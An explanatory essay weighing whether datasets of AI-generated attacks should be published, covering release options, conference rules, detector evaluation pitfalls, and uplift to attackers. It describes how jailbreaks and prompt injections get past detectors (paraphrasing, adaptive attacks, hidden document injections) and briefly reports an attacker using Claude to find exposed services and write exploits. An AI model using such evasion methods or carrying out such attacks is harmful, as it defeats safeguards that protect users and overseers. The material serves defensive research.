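# Should datasets of AI-generated attacks made for defence be openly published?

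## Attack datasets, generators and the choices about releasing them

An attack dataset is a collection of attacks, generated or gathered, that researchers use to train or test defences. The attacks may be manipulated prompts for a chatbot, phishing emails, fake news articles or malicious programs. Defenders need them, just as makers of spam filters need spam, because a filter built without examples of attacks has little basis for recognising one. But attackers can also read a published dataset, and some of the attacks in it work. Whoever builds one therefore has to choose between publishing it, restricting access to it and keeping it private.

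An attack dataset often comes with a generator, which is a model trained to produce new attacks of a given kind, and a detector, which is a classifier that labels each input as an attack or harmless. One project can produce all three. The team trains a language model on some known attacks, or instructs an existing model to write variations of them. It runs the resulting attacks against the systems it wants to protect and records the attack success rate, which is the share that achieve their aim. The team saves the attacks in a file, often with labels for what worked. It then adds harmless inputs, because a detector that flags everything would catch every attack and still be useless. It trains the detector on part of this mixture and tests it on the rest.

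For *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write five paraphrases of each of 60 attack templates, then sent the 300 results to small test servers. One server had a filter that looked for known attack phrases using eight fixed patterns. Paraphrasing reduced the share of jailbreaks it blocked by 15 percentage points, and the share of attempts to extract the system's hidden instructions by 25 points. The filter was crude, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about better detectors. Maiorano put the test servers, the original attacks and all the paraphrases online. There was no generator to release, because an ordinary commercial model wrote the paraphrases.

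### The main kinds of attack dataset

Two kinds of attack target AI models directly. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who writes a prompt to get the model to give help it should refuse. In a prompt injection, someone else plants text in material the model reads, such as a web page or an incoming email, to make the model follow their instructions. The user is usually the victim of a prompt injection.

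Other collections contain attacks on people. Phishing messages trick the reader into handing over a password or money. Machine-written disinformation consists of false articles and posts written by a language model. Deepfakes are synthetic images, recordings or videos of real people doing or saying things they never did or said. Detectors for these attacks look for signs of fraud or machine authorship.

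Malware datasets contain malicious programs, including variants that a generator has altered to get past antivirus software. Redesigned toxin sequences differ from the other attack data because the eventual harm is physical. Software changes the sequence of a known toxin so that it looks unfamiliar but may keep its effect. Companies that make DNA to order screen what their customers ask for, and researchers use redesigned sequences to test whether the screening detects them.

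Some kinds of attack data stay useful to attackers much longer than others. If a developer retrains a model to resist a particular jailbreak, the published text loses much of its value to attackers. There is no equivalent fix for the people who receive phishing messages, and a toxin that works today will still work in ten years. A release policy that suits jailbreaks may therefore be badly wrong for toxins.

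### What a team can release

A typical project has at least six parts, which help defenders and attackers in different ways, but researchers tend to talk about releasing "the dataset" as if it were one thing.

| Part | Main use to a defender | Main use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Findings (success rates, kinds of attack that worked) | Show which weaknesses to fix first | Show which kinds of attack are worth trying |
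| Code that runs and scores the attacks | Lets others repeat the test on their own systems | Saves the work of automating attempts |
| Attack texts (or images, programs, sequences) | Training and test material for detectors | Ready-made material, especially if labels show what worked |
| Model responses | Let others check how the team scored success | May contain the harmful content itself |
| Generator weights | Fresh attacks for testing once the old ones are stale | Fresh attacks on demand, including for new targets |
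| Detector weights | A working defence at little cost | A private copy to practise against |

Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run the model without its maker's knowledge. The last row matters mainly because of adaptive attackers, who study a defence and change their attacks to get past it.

Existing projects have divided these parts differently. *ClearHarm* (Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) openly released 179 questions about weapons, written by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that a model should always refuse to answer. The dataset contains neither answers nor jailbreaks, so a malicious reader gains little beyond a list of things to ask. *JailbreakQR* contains 400 jailbreak prompts, some of them successful, paired with the responses they drew. Anyone who wants the data must request access and accept a data use agreement. Restricting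 responses more than questions seems right, since a response can be harmful even when the reader has no model to query.

For each part, the options run from full publication to silence. Full publication means that anyone can download the material, often under a licence that permits nearly any use. A staged release starts with weaker versions and adds stronger ones later, while the team watches for misuse. In coordinated disclosure, the team first tells those who can fix the flaw, then tells the public after an agreed or fixed delay, called the embargo. Gated access gives material only to people who identify themselves and accept conditions. A more cautious team might publish a sample, share the files only with the companies whose products it attacked, or describe its findings and keep everything else. Silence means not publishing even the findings. A team can choose differently for each part.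 For example, it could publish the detector, gate the attack texts and delete the generator.

### How much is already public

Much of the data on attacks against language models is public. For *SoK*, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 272 studies of these attacks and the defences against them. They also merged prompt collections that other researchers had released into one file, JailbreakDB, which holds 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources and 1,094,122 harmless prompts from 14 sources. The file is on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. They also published code for 20 attack methods and a second dataset with 166,200 records of how 11 models answered harmful requests, with and without attacks and defences.

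The figure of 445,752 somewhat overstates the number of attacks in JailbreakDB, because it includes harmful requests that use no technique for getting past a refusal. A column in the file distinguishes these from the other prompts. The dataset does not record whether each prompt succeeded, and Hong and colleagues did not use it in their main experiments. It is not known how many of the prompts still work on current models.

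*SafetyPrompts*, by Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, reviewed 144 open datasets for evaluating or improving the safety of language models. Many of these contain no attacks (33 test for social bias, for instance). Researchers published nine of the datasets by the end of 2020, 43 in 2023 and 59 in 2024. Thirteen datasets designed to elicit unsafe answers from safety-trained models, often by jailbreaking, appeared from August 2023 onwards. Language models wrote all the content of 21 of the 102 datasets released since 2023. Licences were mostly permissive. The MIT License, which allows almost any use, covered 58 datasets, and only two had a more restrictive custom licence.

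Röttger and colleagues included only datasets that anyone could download from GitHub or Hugging Face, so their review can't show how many teams withheld data. Their figures on companies suggest that much is withheld. Of 29 releases of leading models as of July 2024, 16 came with numerical safety results. Developers used undisclosed test data in 11 of those 16, and only undisclosed data in three.

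### The case for openness and the case for restraint

One argument for openness is that a public dataset lets people train a detector without generating and testing thousands of attacks themselves. Most people who build products on top of language models don't work for the companies that train them, and they lack the resources to produce attacks on that scale. A shared dataset also lets them compare their detector with others on the same material. A large and varied collection is more useful to defenders than to attackers, because a defender has to cover the whole range of attacks, while an attacker needs only one that works and may well find it without the dataset.

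Openness also lets outsiders check results, which this field badly needs. Hong and colleagues took the saved outputs of one jailbreak method and ran them twice through the same automated judge, a model that labels answers as harmful or harmless. Depending on which model had helped to write the attacks, the judge labelled 83 to 94% of the outputs harmful when each was paired with the attack prompt, but 3 to 18% when each was paired with the original request. Readers cannot discover a problem like this from the published success rate alone. They need the responses, which are among the riskier parts to release.

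Advocates of restraint can accept most of this and still object to publication. They can argue that writing a plausible attack is now easy, and that the hard part is finding out which attacks work on which systems, which a dataset with success labels reveals. Attackers can also use a published attack the same day, while defenders have to retrain a detector and get it into products, which some of them will never do. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) makes the general point that security research can enable malicious actors by disclosing tools and methods.

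Publication is also hard to undo, whereas a team that holds its dataset back can still release it later. Of the 59 datasets from 2024 that Röttger and colleagues reviewed, 34 took some or all of their content from older datasets, and JailbreakDB is made up of content taken this way. If a team deletes its dataset a year after publishing it, copies will probably remain in other people's collections.

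Much of the disagreement is about how many defenders would use the material and about uplift, the increase in what attackers can do because of a release. Uplift depends on counterfactual possession, which is whether attackers would have had the same knowledge or material even if nobody had published it. Because JailbreakDB is already online, another thousand jailbreaks of familiar types would probably add very little to what attackers have. That reasoning doesn't apply to a new type of attack, or to material such as toxin sequences, for which there may be no comparable public collection.

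### Who decides, and what the rules encourage

The authors first decide whether to release a dataset, but their laboratory or employer may overrule them. Hosting sites also influence the decision through their terms of service. For academic researchers, the strongest pressure probably comes from conferences, which can make publishing the data a condition of accepting the paper.

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has a track for evaluations and datasets. Its 2026 rules require authors to make their data and code public by the deadline for the final version. If their main contribution is a data generator, they must supply the code when they submit. Authors who don't publish their data risk having their paper removed from the proceedings, according to the NeurIPS hosting guidelines. The conference's answers to authors' questions say that the same hosting rules apply to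 synthetic data, and that authors may keep a private test set if the public portion is the main contribution (NeurIPS, 2026).

NeurIPS permits gated access only as an exception, where the public good requires it and where an established procedure exists that is open to a large section of the public, gives access quickly and will last for many years. Its example is sensitive medical data. It can reject a submission without review for misusing the exception. A team with an attack dataset could argue that it qualifies too, but it would have to make the case itself, and a form that the team reads and approves by hand would probably not count as quick and established.

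Other NeurIPS documents lean towards caution. Under the code of ethics in the NeurIPS handbook, models with a high risk of misuse should have safeguards, and authors who expose a security flaw should follow the system owner's disclosure procedure. The NeurIPS reviewer guidelines list a child-safety dataset without appropriate gated access as an example of a paper that may need an ethics review. Authors must also describe their data's limits and intended uses in a machine-readable file, and reviewers will see a flag if those fields are missing (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026, *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*). A statement of intended use informs honest readers but does not prevent others from misusing the data.

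The USENIX Security Symposium, a leading security conference, gives authors more room to withhold material. In the preliminary call for its 2027 meeting, USENIX requires every paper to have an "Open Science" appendix that lists the artifacts (data, code, models and so on) or explains their absence. To have a paper accepted, authors must publish every submitted artifact that they can make public. But USENIX accepts "adversarial risk" as a valid reason to withhold an artifact, and asks authors to show such material to the reviewers in confidence where they can. The 2026 wording was narrower. USENIX referred to keeping adversarial methods out of use until defences were in place, which implies that the withholding would be temporary.

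The 2026 rules also required an ethics appendix with an analysis of everyone the research might affect. For 2027 USENIX only recommends one, although reviewers can still reject a paper on ethical grounds. As a result, a team must explain in writing why it wants to withhold an attack dataset, but not why it wants to publish one.

Other conferences have different rules. For 2027, IEEE S&P, another top security conference, strongly encourages authors to share artifacts but does not require it. ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers for the main language-technology conferences, suggests reducing risk by gating the release of models and publishing defences along with attacks. Nearly half of the datasets Röttger and colleagues reviewed appeared at these conferences. In *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues examined 99 calls for papers from the four top security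 conferences and interviewed 20 researchers, who complained that rules differed between conferences and changed from year to year. When USENIX Security made ethics sections mandatory for 2025, over 20% of the papers in the first round failed, mainly because the section was missing.

### An invented team

Suppose four university researchers, the Larkfield team, study AI assistants that read their users' email. They have trained a generator built on an open-weight language model and used it to write 20,000 prompt injections. They tested these on four commercial assistants, kept every response, and found that 3,000 worked on at least one assistant. They then trained a detector on 16,000 of the injections and a large stock of harmless emails, and set aside the other 4,000 injections for testing.

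The team wants to submit to USENIX Security by January 26, 2027. Its artifacts would be due three days later, and it would hear the outcome on May 6. The final paper would be due by June 3, for publication on August 11. One member wants to put everything on Hugging Face, including the generator, while another would release only the detector. The team hasn't yet told any of the four companies.

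## Measuring what a published dataset adds to detection

Teams usually publish attack datasets to help people build better detectors. Before release, a team can check whether its dataset would do this by training the same detector twice, once on already public attacks and once on those attacks plus its own, and comparing how many attacks each version catches. The difference is what the dataset adds, but several common mistakes inflate it.

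### How to run the comparison

A detector gives each input a score and flags the inputs that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless inputs. Comparing a detector trained with the dataset to one trained without it therefore means little unless both have the same false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless inputs they flag. That rate also has to be low, because attacks are rare. If an assistant reads 100,000 emails a day and 20 of them contain a prompt injection, a false-alarm rate of 1% means about 1,000 false alarms a day. At 5% there would be about 5,000, and people would probably switch the detector off.

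A sound comparison has five steps:

1. Gather the public attacks of the relevant kind, and harmless inputs that resemble real traffic.
2. Train one version of the detector on the public attacks and another on the public attacks plus the new ones, with the same model and settings.
3. Set each version's threshold so that it flags 1% of a separate set of real, harmless inputs.
4. Test both versions on attacks from sources that contributed nothing to either training set.
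5. Report the share caught for each kind of attack separately, and repeat the whole exercise with different random samples of the training data.

The Larkfield team's plan fails at step 4. It set aside 4,000 of its 20,000 injections for testing, but one generator produced all 20,000. A detector that has learned the generator's patterns will do well on the 4,000 even if it is no better at catching other injections. The team needs to test on injections that other people wrote. If training on the dataset raises the share of these that a detector catches from 40% to 55%, the dataset adds 15 percentage points. If the share rises only to 41%, the defensive case for publishing is weak.

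Step 3 matters because a team that lets its false-alarm rate drift by two points could easily credit its dataset with an improvement that came from the threshold. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors that read a language model's internal activity, using twelve families of jailbreak and four models. With thresholds set to give 5% false alarms on a curated set of instructions, a detector called MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model. Resetting the threshold on real prompts brought false alarms back to about 5%, but on Llama-2 the average share of attacks caught fell from 96.5% to 57%. For one family of jailbreaks on that model, the share caught rose from 11% to 100% as the false-alarm rate went from 5.4% to 7.6%.

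Many papers avoid choosing a threshold and report AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless input. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. But AUC averages over all possible thresholds, including some that would flag half of all harmless inputs. Tehabsim and colleagues found a family of jailbreaks for which MTK had an AUC of 0.918 on Llama-3, yet it caught only 0.2% of them at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. This is possible because the attacks outscored about 92% of harmless prompts on average, but almost none outscored the top few per cent. With false alarms held to about 1%, none of the four detectors caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average, although their average AUCs went as high as 0.962. A dataset can therefore raise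 a detector's AUC without helping it catch more attacks at a threshold that people would use.

### When a few examples do the work of thousands

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) provides early evidence for sharing examples. The researchers took six jailbreak strategies and assumed that a defender had seen one successful example of each. A language model wrote 1,000 variants per strategy, aimed at different harmful requests. The researchers then trained an existing detector, Meta's Llama Guard 2, on the variants and on harmless prompts, and set its threshold to keep the refusal rate unchanged. On average across three protected models, the success rate of new jailbreaks that used the same strategies fell more than 240-fold. For modified versions of the strategies, which the detector had not seen, it fell more than 15-fold.

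Much of the benefit came from the variants. When Peng and colleagues trained the detector on only the original examples, repeated to give the same amount of training data, jailbreaks succeeded about 12% of the time on average across the familiar and modified attacks. With all the variants, the figure was about 1.3%. A plausible explanation is that a single example contains the strategy but doesn't show which parts are essential and which are incidental, such as the topic. A thousand variants on different topics make the distinction clear, and a language model can write them easily.

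If this holds for other kinds of attack, a defender with a language model needs one good example of each strategy and can generate the rest. The Larkfield team's 20,000 injections may contain only a few dozen distinct strategies. It could pick one example of each, generate variants, train a detector on those and compare it with one trained on all 16,000 training injections. If the two perform about equally well, then nearly all the defensive value lies in a few dozen examples, and the team could share those with far less material going to attackers. (A few dozen working attacks could still do harm, of course, and an attacker can generate variants too.)

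The modified attacks were all versions of the same six strategies, so the experiment provides no evidence about other strategies. Peng and colleagues also assumed that someone notices the first successful jailbreak and that it does little damage in the meantime. That assumption is reasonable for many chatbot abuses but not for an attack that does serious harm the first time it works. They add that attackers who know about the method might design attacks that evade it.

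Later work has shown that adding examples can have side effects. MTK compares each prompt with a bank of 1,600 reference prompts, half of them malicious. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the malicious ones with examples resembling a family of jailbreaks that MTK was mostly missing, then reset the threshold to allow 5% false alarms. This is close to testing a detector with and without a new dataset.

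| Protected model | Targeted family caught, before | Targeted family caught, after | Other eleven families caught, before | Other eleven families caught, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 72.7% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 100% | 56.3% | 49.2% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 9.5% |

Using 200 ordinary malicious prompts instead left the Llama-3 and Vicuna results almost unchanged, so the kind of example mattered. On three of the models, the new examples improved detection of the attacks they were meant to catch but somewhat worsened detection of everything else. On Mistral, they worsened both. MTK compares inputs with stored examples, and a conventionally trained classifier may react differently. Still, a team that reports only improved detection of its own kind of attack may be hiding worse detection of others.

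### Testing on sources the detector has never seen

The standard way to test a detector is cross-validation. Researchers mix all their datasets together, split the mixture into (say) five parts, train on four parts and test on the fifth, and rotate until each part has served as the test. Every dataset then contributes to both training and testing. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, compared this with leave-one-dataset-out testing, which works as follows:

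1. Remove one whole dataset from the collection.
2. Train the detector on all the others.
3. Score every prompt in the dataset that was left out.
4. Put it back, remove the next one, and repeat until each dataset has had its turn.
5. Pool all the scores and calculate a single AUC.

Fomin used 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, and trained detectors on the internal activity of four language models. For Llama-3.1-8B, cross-validation gave an AUC of 0.996 and leave-one-dataset-out testing gave 0.912. These scores mean the detector ranked an attack below a harmless prompt 0.4% of the time in the first test and 8.8% in the second, 22 times as often. Across the four models, cross-validation overstated AUC by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

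One likely reason is that a detector can succeed by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts, so anything that identifies one of these datasets, such as the layout of an email, also shows whether the prompt is an attack. Fomin trained a classifier to name a prompt's dataset, and it was right 96.6% of the time.

Fomin then looked at the 50 features with the most weight in the detector's decisions. Each feature is a pattern that a separate tool had found in the model's internal activity. Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and divided each feature's resulting weight by its weight when all the datasets were included. If a feature's lowest ratio was 0.5 or less, Fomin counted it as a dataset shortcut, because its usefulness depended heavily on one dataset. By this measure, 28% of the top features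 were shortcuts on one model and 44% on another. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, and other reasonable choices gave figures from 14% to 56%.

The overstatement is well established, but its explanation is less so. Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the drop in AUC. Deleting the 14 shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B lowered AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Seven standard remedies also failed to close the gap.

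Leave-one-dataset-out testing is also an easy first check on a new dataset. The team trains a detector on all the other datasets and measures how many of the new attacks it already catches. At a fairly generous threshold, with 6.8% false alarms, Fomin's detector caught 98.9% of the attacks in one dataset it had never seen and 42.8% in another. A detector trained on the other datasets would gain little from adding the first. It might gain more from the second, though a low score doesn't prove that training on a dataset would help to catch attacks from other sources. The most relevant result for the Larkfield team is that the detector caught 71.4% of the attacks in LLMail-Inject, a public dataset of injections from a contest to attack an email assistant. The team could use that dataset as one of its outside tests. It should also plant its injections in the same sorts of email that it uses as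 harmless examples, or the type of email will give detectors another shortcut.

Other results from 2026 confirm that detectors do much worse on prompts from sources they weren't trained on. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) trained a range of detectors and tested them on three outside collections. At a 5% false alarm rate, one of the stronger detectors caught 95.7% of attacks from its training sources but 58.3% from the first outside collection. The training set had only 694 prompts, so a larger one might have reduced the drop. No detector was best in every test, and a simple model that counts words and phrases had the best overall score where the harmless prompts contained suspicious-looking words.

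Detection also depends on the type of attack. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three free detectors, one from ProtectAI and two from Meta, with each threshold set to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in one dataset. At those thresholds, the detectors missed between 1% and 14% of jailbreaks, but they missed 69%, 69% and 97% of injections that sat inside a document and changed what the assistant did without mentioning anything harmful. Biswas also showed that the missed injections worked about as often as the ones the detectors caught. These miss rates are more important than the near-zero scores the detectors gave missed attacks, which Biswas emphasises as a sign of near-certainty. All three thresholds were below 0.03, so any missed attack had to score near zero.

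This suggests that new examples of hidden injections, like the Larkfield team's, would add more to detection than another collection of jailbreaks would. But the injections Biswas used came from a public dataset, so a shortage of examples is unlikely to be the whole problem.

### When the test data is flawed

Even a test set from an outside source gives misleading results if the detector has already trained on it, a problem called test-set contamination. This is easy to cause by accident because detector makers and test makers collect attacks from the same public sites. *Independent Jailbreak Datasets for LLM Guardrail Evaluation*, a pair of datasets built for a thesis on the problem, reports that on average over 65% of the prompts in popular attack-testing tools were also in the training data of the detectors under test. The thesis offers prompts filtered to remove this overlap.

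Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared how ten public detectors handled published prompts and 145 new ones. All ten did worse on the new prompts. The best performer on published prompts, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, fell from 91.0% correct to 33.8%, while one of IBM's detectors fell only from 56.2% to 49.7%. Contamination, meaning that the detectors had been trained on the published prompts, could explain the pattern, but Young says this isn't proven. The two sets also differed in style, since the new prompts placed harmful requests in a professional setting, while the published ones were mostly blatant. Nearly all the new prompts were harmful (135 of 145), whereas the published set seems to include about 500 harmless conversations, which most detectors handled well.

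*GuardNet* (2026) reports a more dramatic example, but it may mostly show that the detector was tested on the wrong task. ProtectAI's detector reportedly had an F1 score of 1.000 on a test that overlapped with public data, and 0.000 on 200 prompts from another benchmark, JailbreakBench. (F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and is zero if the detector catches nothing.) *GuardNet* treats this as a sign of memorisation. However, the harmful prompts in that part of JailbreakBench are plain harmful requests, and ProtectAI built its detector to find prompt injections. Fomin found that it caught 0% of plain harmful requests in other datasets too.

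Test sets can also be unrealistic. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that over 45% of the 520 requests in AdvBench, a widely used dataset of harmful requests, were near-identical to others in the dataset. They also found that the average attack success rate across ten models rose from 3.86% to 87.54% when the requests no longer contained overtly alarming words. Peng and colleagues drew their harmful requests from AdvBench. They used different requests for training and testing, but because AdvBench contains so many near-copies, some of the test requests were probably very similar to ones the detector had trained on.

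The public collections lack varied and realistic attacks, so a dataset that has them will add most to detection. It will probably also be more useful to attackers than a list of blatant requests that every model refuses, which makes it harder to decide whether to publish.

### Attackers who adapt

All the tests so far use attacks written in advance, whereas an adaptive attacker keeps changing the attack until it works. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, used adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

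Three of the 12 defences involved training a model to resist attacks prepared in advance, which is one of the main uses of a published dataset. One of these had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a standard set of prompt injections, and adaptive attacks raised it to 96%. Adaptive jailbreaks succeeded against another every time. Four other defences were detectors. Attacks got past three of them more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time. Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with over 500 participants, who found successful attacks in every case tested.

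Attack datasets may still be useful for training. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power, and their automated attack on the detectors had access to the detector's score after each attempt. Many real attackers copy an attack from the internet and give up if it fails. Nasr and colleagues think detectors are worth having against unsophisticated attackers.

However, a gain measured on fixed attacks only shows that the detector is better against people who don't adapt, and a team should say so when reporting it. The team could also have a few skilled people, or an automated attacker with a fixed budget, try to beat the detector trained with the new data and the one trained without it. If the first takes 200 attempts to defeat and the second takes 20, the data has made the detector harder to beat, even though both versions eventually fail. If both take 20, the improvement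 on fixed attacks would help little against a determined opponent.

Nasr and colleagues note that training on a fixed set of attacks failed for image classifiers too, and that meaningful robustness came only from methods that generate fresh attacks during training, aimed at the model's current state. Even then, the protection applied only to the types of attack used in training. A file of 20,000 injections can't support this kind of training by itself, but a generator might. The Larkfield team's generator could therefore be more useful to defenders than all the injections it has produced so far.

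### Whether published attacks lead to defences

A published dataset improves detection only if people use it for that purpose. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, argues that AI security research rewards finding weaknesses more than fixing them, and that it should encourage more work on defences without cutting back research on attacks. Zhang counted the attack and defence papers covered by 21 surveys of the field. In the 15 surveys that allowed a ratio to be calculated, the average was 2.15 attack papers per defence paper, with a range of 0.3 to 5.1. A few surveys with high ratios raise that average, and the median is 1.81. A second count, based on 16 papers that systematise parts of the field, found 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1.

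The imbalance varies a good deal by venue. In the second count, attack papers outnumbered defence papers by 3.5 to 1 at USENIX Security and 3 to 1 at IEEE S&P. Defence papers slightly or moderately outnumbered attack papers at the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI.

Zhang suggests several reasons for the imbalance. An attack paper needs to break only one system under favourable conditions, while reviewers expect a defence to survive many attacks without making the system slower or less useful. Companies may also have defences they never publish. Zhang considers the objection that a young field has to map the threats first, and replies that the gap widened as the field grew. Zhang partly accepts another objection, that defences exist but are too hard to put into products. Where that is true, another attack dataset would not help much, because the obstacle is engineering.

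These counts are weak evidence about publishing attack datasets. Zhang left out papers whose main contribution was a dataset or a benchmark, and did not trace any defence back to the attacks that prompted it. One good defence can also deal with many attacks, so a ratio of two to one is equally compatible with defenders keeping up and with most attacks going unanswered.

Contamination is more direct evidence that published attacks reach defences. If over 65% of the prompts in testing tools are also in detectors' training data, the detectors' makers must be collecting public attacks and training on them. There is much less evidence that this training makes detectors good at catching new attacks.

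### Checking vendors' detectors

Advocates of publication reasonably reply that attack data is useful for testing detectors even when training on it does little to improve them. Companies advertise their detectors with their own figures, which outsiders can't check without attacks to run.

ProtectAI's detector shows how much outsiders can learn from shared data. Five separate groups have tested it:

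- Fomin found that it caught 8% of injections hidden in outside material, with 4.2% false alarms.
- Biswas found that, at a threshold chosen to give 1% false alarms on one dataset, it flagged 40% of harmless documents in another.
- Akinrele and Gowda found that it caught almost nothing at 5% false alarms when the harmless prompts contained suspicious-looking words, but beat the best of their own detectors on conventional injections at the same rate.
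- Nasr and colleagues got past it more than 90% of the time.
- *GuardNet* contributed the contrast between 1.000 and 0.000.

Nobody could have made this assessment from the company's own figures, and most of it depends on public datasets. It also shows buyers that the detector is reasonable for one job and poor for others.

Publication gradually makes a test less reliable. Once attacks are public, vendors can train on them, deliberately or not, and a high score is then weaker evidence of performance on new attacks. Withholding the attacks avoids this but makes the results harder to check. Young kept the detailed attack templates private to prevent misuse, so other researchers can't fully repeat the test or find out how much of the drop came from the unusual style of the prompts. Some projects compromise by keeping a private test set alongside the public data.

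Testing a detector takes far fewer attacks than training one. Young's 145 prompts gave a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, small enough to establish a drop of 57 points. With 400 attacks, the margin would be at most about 5 points. The Larkfield team could publish 400 varied injections for testing detectors and hold back the other 19,600. Once vendors have had time to train on the first 400, the team could release another 400, provided these use different strategies from the first.

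## Estimating what a published dataset adds to attackers' abilities

To estimate uplift, a team has to ask who the attackers are, what they already have and how much work the dataset would save them. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) breaks the problem into factors to examine one at a time.

Shevlane and Dafoe were responding to a dispute about GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in stages from 2019. Critics of the delay used arguments from software security, where developers can often fix a published flaw within weeks and send the fix to users automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe replied that AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits, which are much harder to change. In one fraud, criminals used synthetic speech to impersonate a chief executive on the phone. This worked because people recognise each other by voice, a habit that no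 software update will change. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would be bad for security in a significant fraction of AI cases. They deliberately left out other benefits of openness, such as faster scientific progress, so their analysis alone isn't enough to decide whether to publish.

### Shevlane and Dafoe's factors

Publishing a dataset helps attackers less if they would have made the same material themselves or got it from other attackers. How much it helps also depends on whether they would read and understand it, whether it is enough for an attack without much extra money or knowledge, and whether they can adapt its defensive parts for attacks.

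| Factor | Question about the dataset | What the Larkfield team could check |
|---|---|---|
| Independent discovery | Could attackers make equally good attacks themselves? | Whether an ordinary AI model can write working injections without the dataset, and at what cost |
| Sharing among attackers | Do attackers already pass such material around? | Whether similar injections appear on forums and in public collections |
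| Receptiveness | Would attackers notice and understand it? | Whether someone could use the files without reading the paper |
| Sufficiency | What else would an attack need? | How many injections still work if copied unchanged, and what they achieve |
| Transfer from defence to attack | Could attackers use the defensive parts? | How much easier the detector is to evade for someone who has a copy |

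Whether a published dataset is enough to carry out an attack depends on what the attacker already has. To profit from one of the Larkfield team's 3,000 working injections, an attacker would also need victims who use an assistant the injection works on, a way past spam filters and a plan for selling or using whatever the attack obtains. A gang that already sends phishing emails has most of this, so the injections could be nearly all it lacks.

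Attackers can also process material that isn't immediately useful. *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026) cleaned up messy public records and used them to train a small model to write exploits (programs or inputs that take advantage of a software flaw). The Larkfield team's 20,000 injections would be much tidier training data. If the team published them but withheld its generator, a reader with some skill could probably train a similar one.

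Shevlane and Dafoe illustrate transfer with Grover, a generator of fake news articles from the University of Washington. When its makers used their detector to filter out the articles it recognised, the rest were harder to detect unless they retrained the detector on many of them. Someone with a copy of the Larkfield team's detector could filter injections in the same way.

Shevlane and Dafoe apply similar questions to defenders, and also ask how many people would work on a solution, whether an effective one exists and how hard it would be to spread. In the Larkfield team's case, a solution looks easy to spread, because four companies can update their assistants for all their users. It is less clear that an effective solution exists, given how many published defences Nasr and colleagues broke. Shevlane and Dafoe add that large technology companies are often the defenders best able to discover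 an attack by themselves. If the four companies already know about these injections, most of the defensive benefit would go to smaller developers.

### Who gains most

Publication most helps people who can use the material but could not have made it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone" of capability. An intelligence service with its own AI researchers gains little from the Larkfield team's dataset, because it can write injections that work at least as well. Someone who can't send a bulk email also gains little. People such as experienced fraudsters gain more, because they could easily add an injection to an email but don't know which ones work on which assistant.

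The range of attackers who gain from publication depends on the material. If only a handful of scientists could have made a discovery, almost everyone who can apply it gains. If a tool takes hardly any skill to use, even beginners gain. Different parts of a release also help different people. Shevlane and Dafoe expect a new insight to matter most to skilled attackers who couldn't quite have reached it themselves, code to matter more to the less skilled, and model weights to matter most to those who can't afford to train a model.

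If more people were able to carry out cyberattacks, attacks would probably increase. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that a shortage of skilled people has limited cyberattacks more than any shortage of easy targets. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. Many of the rest have escaped attack because attacking them wasn't worth an expert's time, so anything that replaces the expert exposes them to attack.

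AI models change both ends of the zone. They help unskilled people use technical material. Lawfare describes an attacker who gave Claude vague instructions and let it find exposed services, write exploit code and collect data. But models also help people produce attacks they couldn't have produced before. If a widely available model can both invent and apply a kind of attack, the zone shrinks, because few people can use a published example but couldn't get an equivalent one. If models can apply the attack but can't invent it, the zone expands to include almost anyone with access to a model. A team therefore needs to know whether widely available models can produce attacks as good as its own.

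### "Someone else will publish it"

Researchers often defend a risky publication by saying that another group would soon publish the same thing. By the definition of counterfactual possession, that prospect should reduce the estimated uplift, but Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ignore it and ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". Suppose ten groups have similar attacks and each publishes because the other nine probably will. Each group's prediction comes true, but only because all ten reasoned this way. If none of them had published, attackers would have had to make the attacks themselves.

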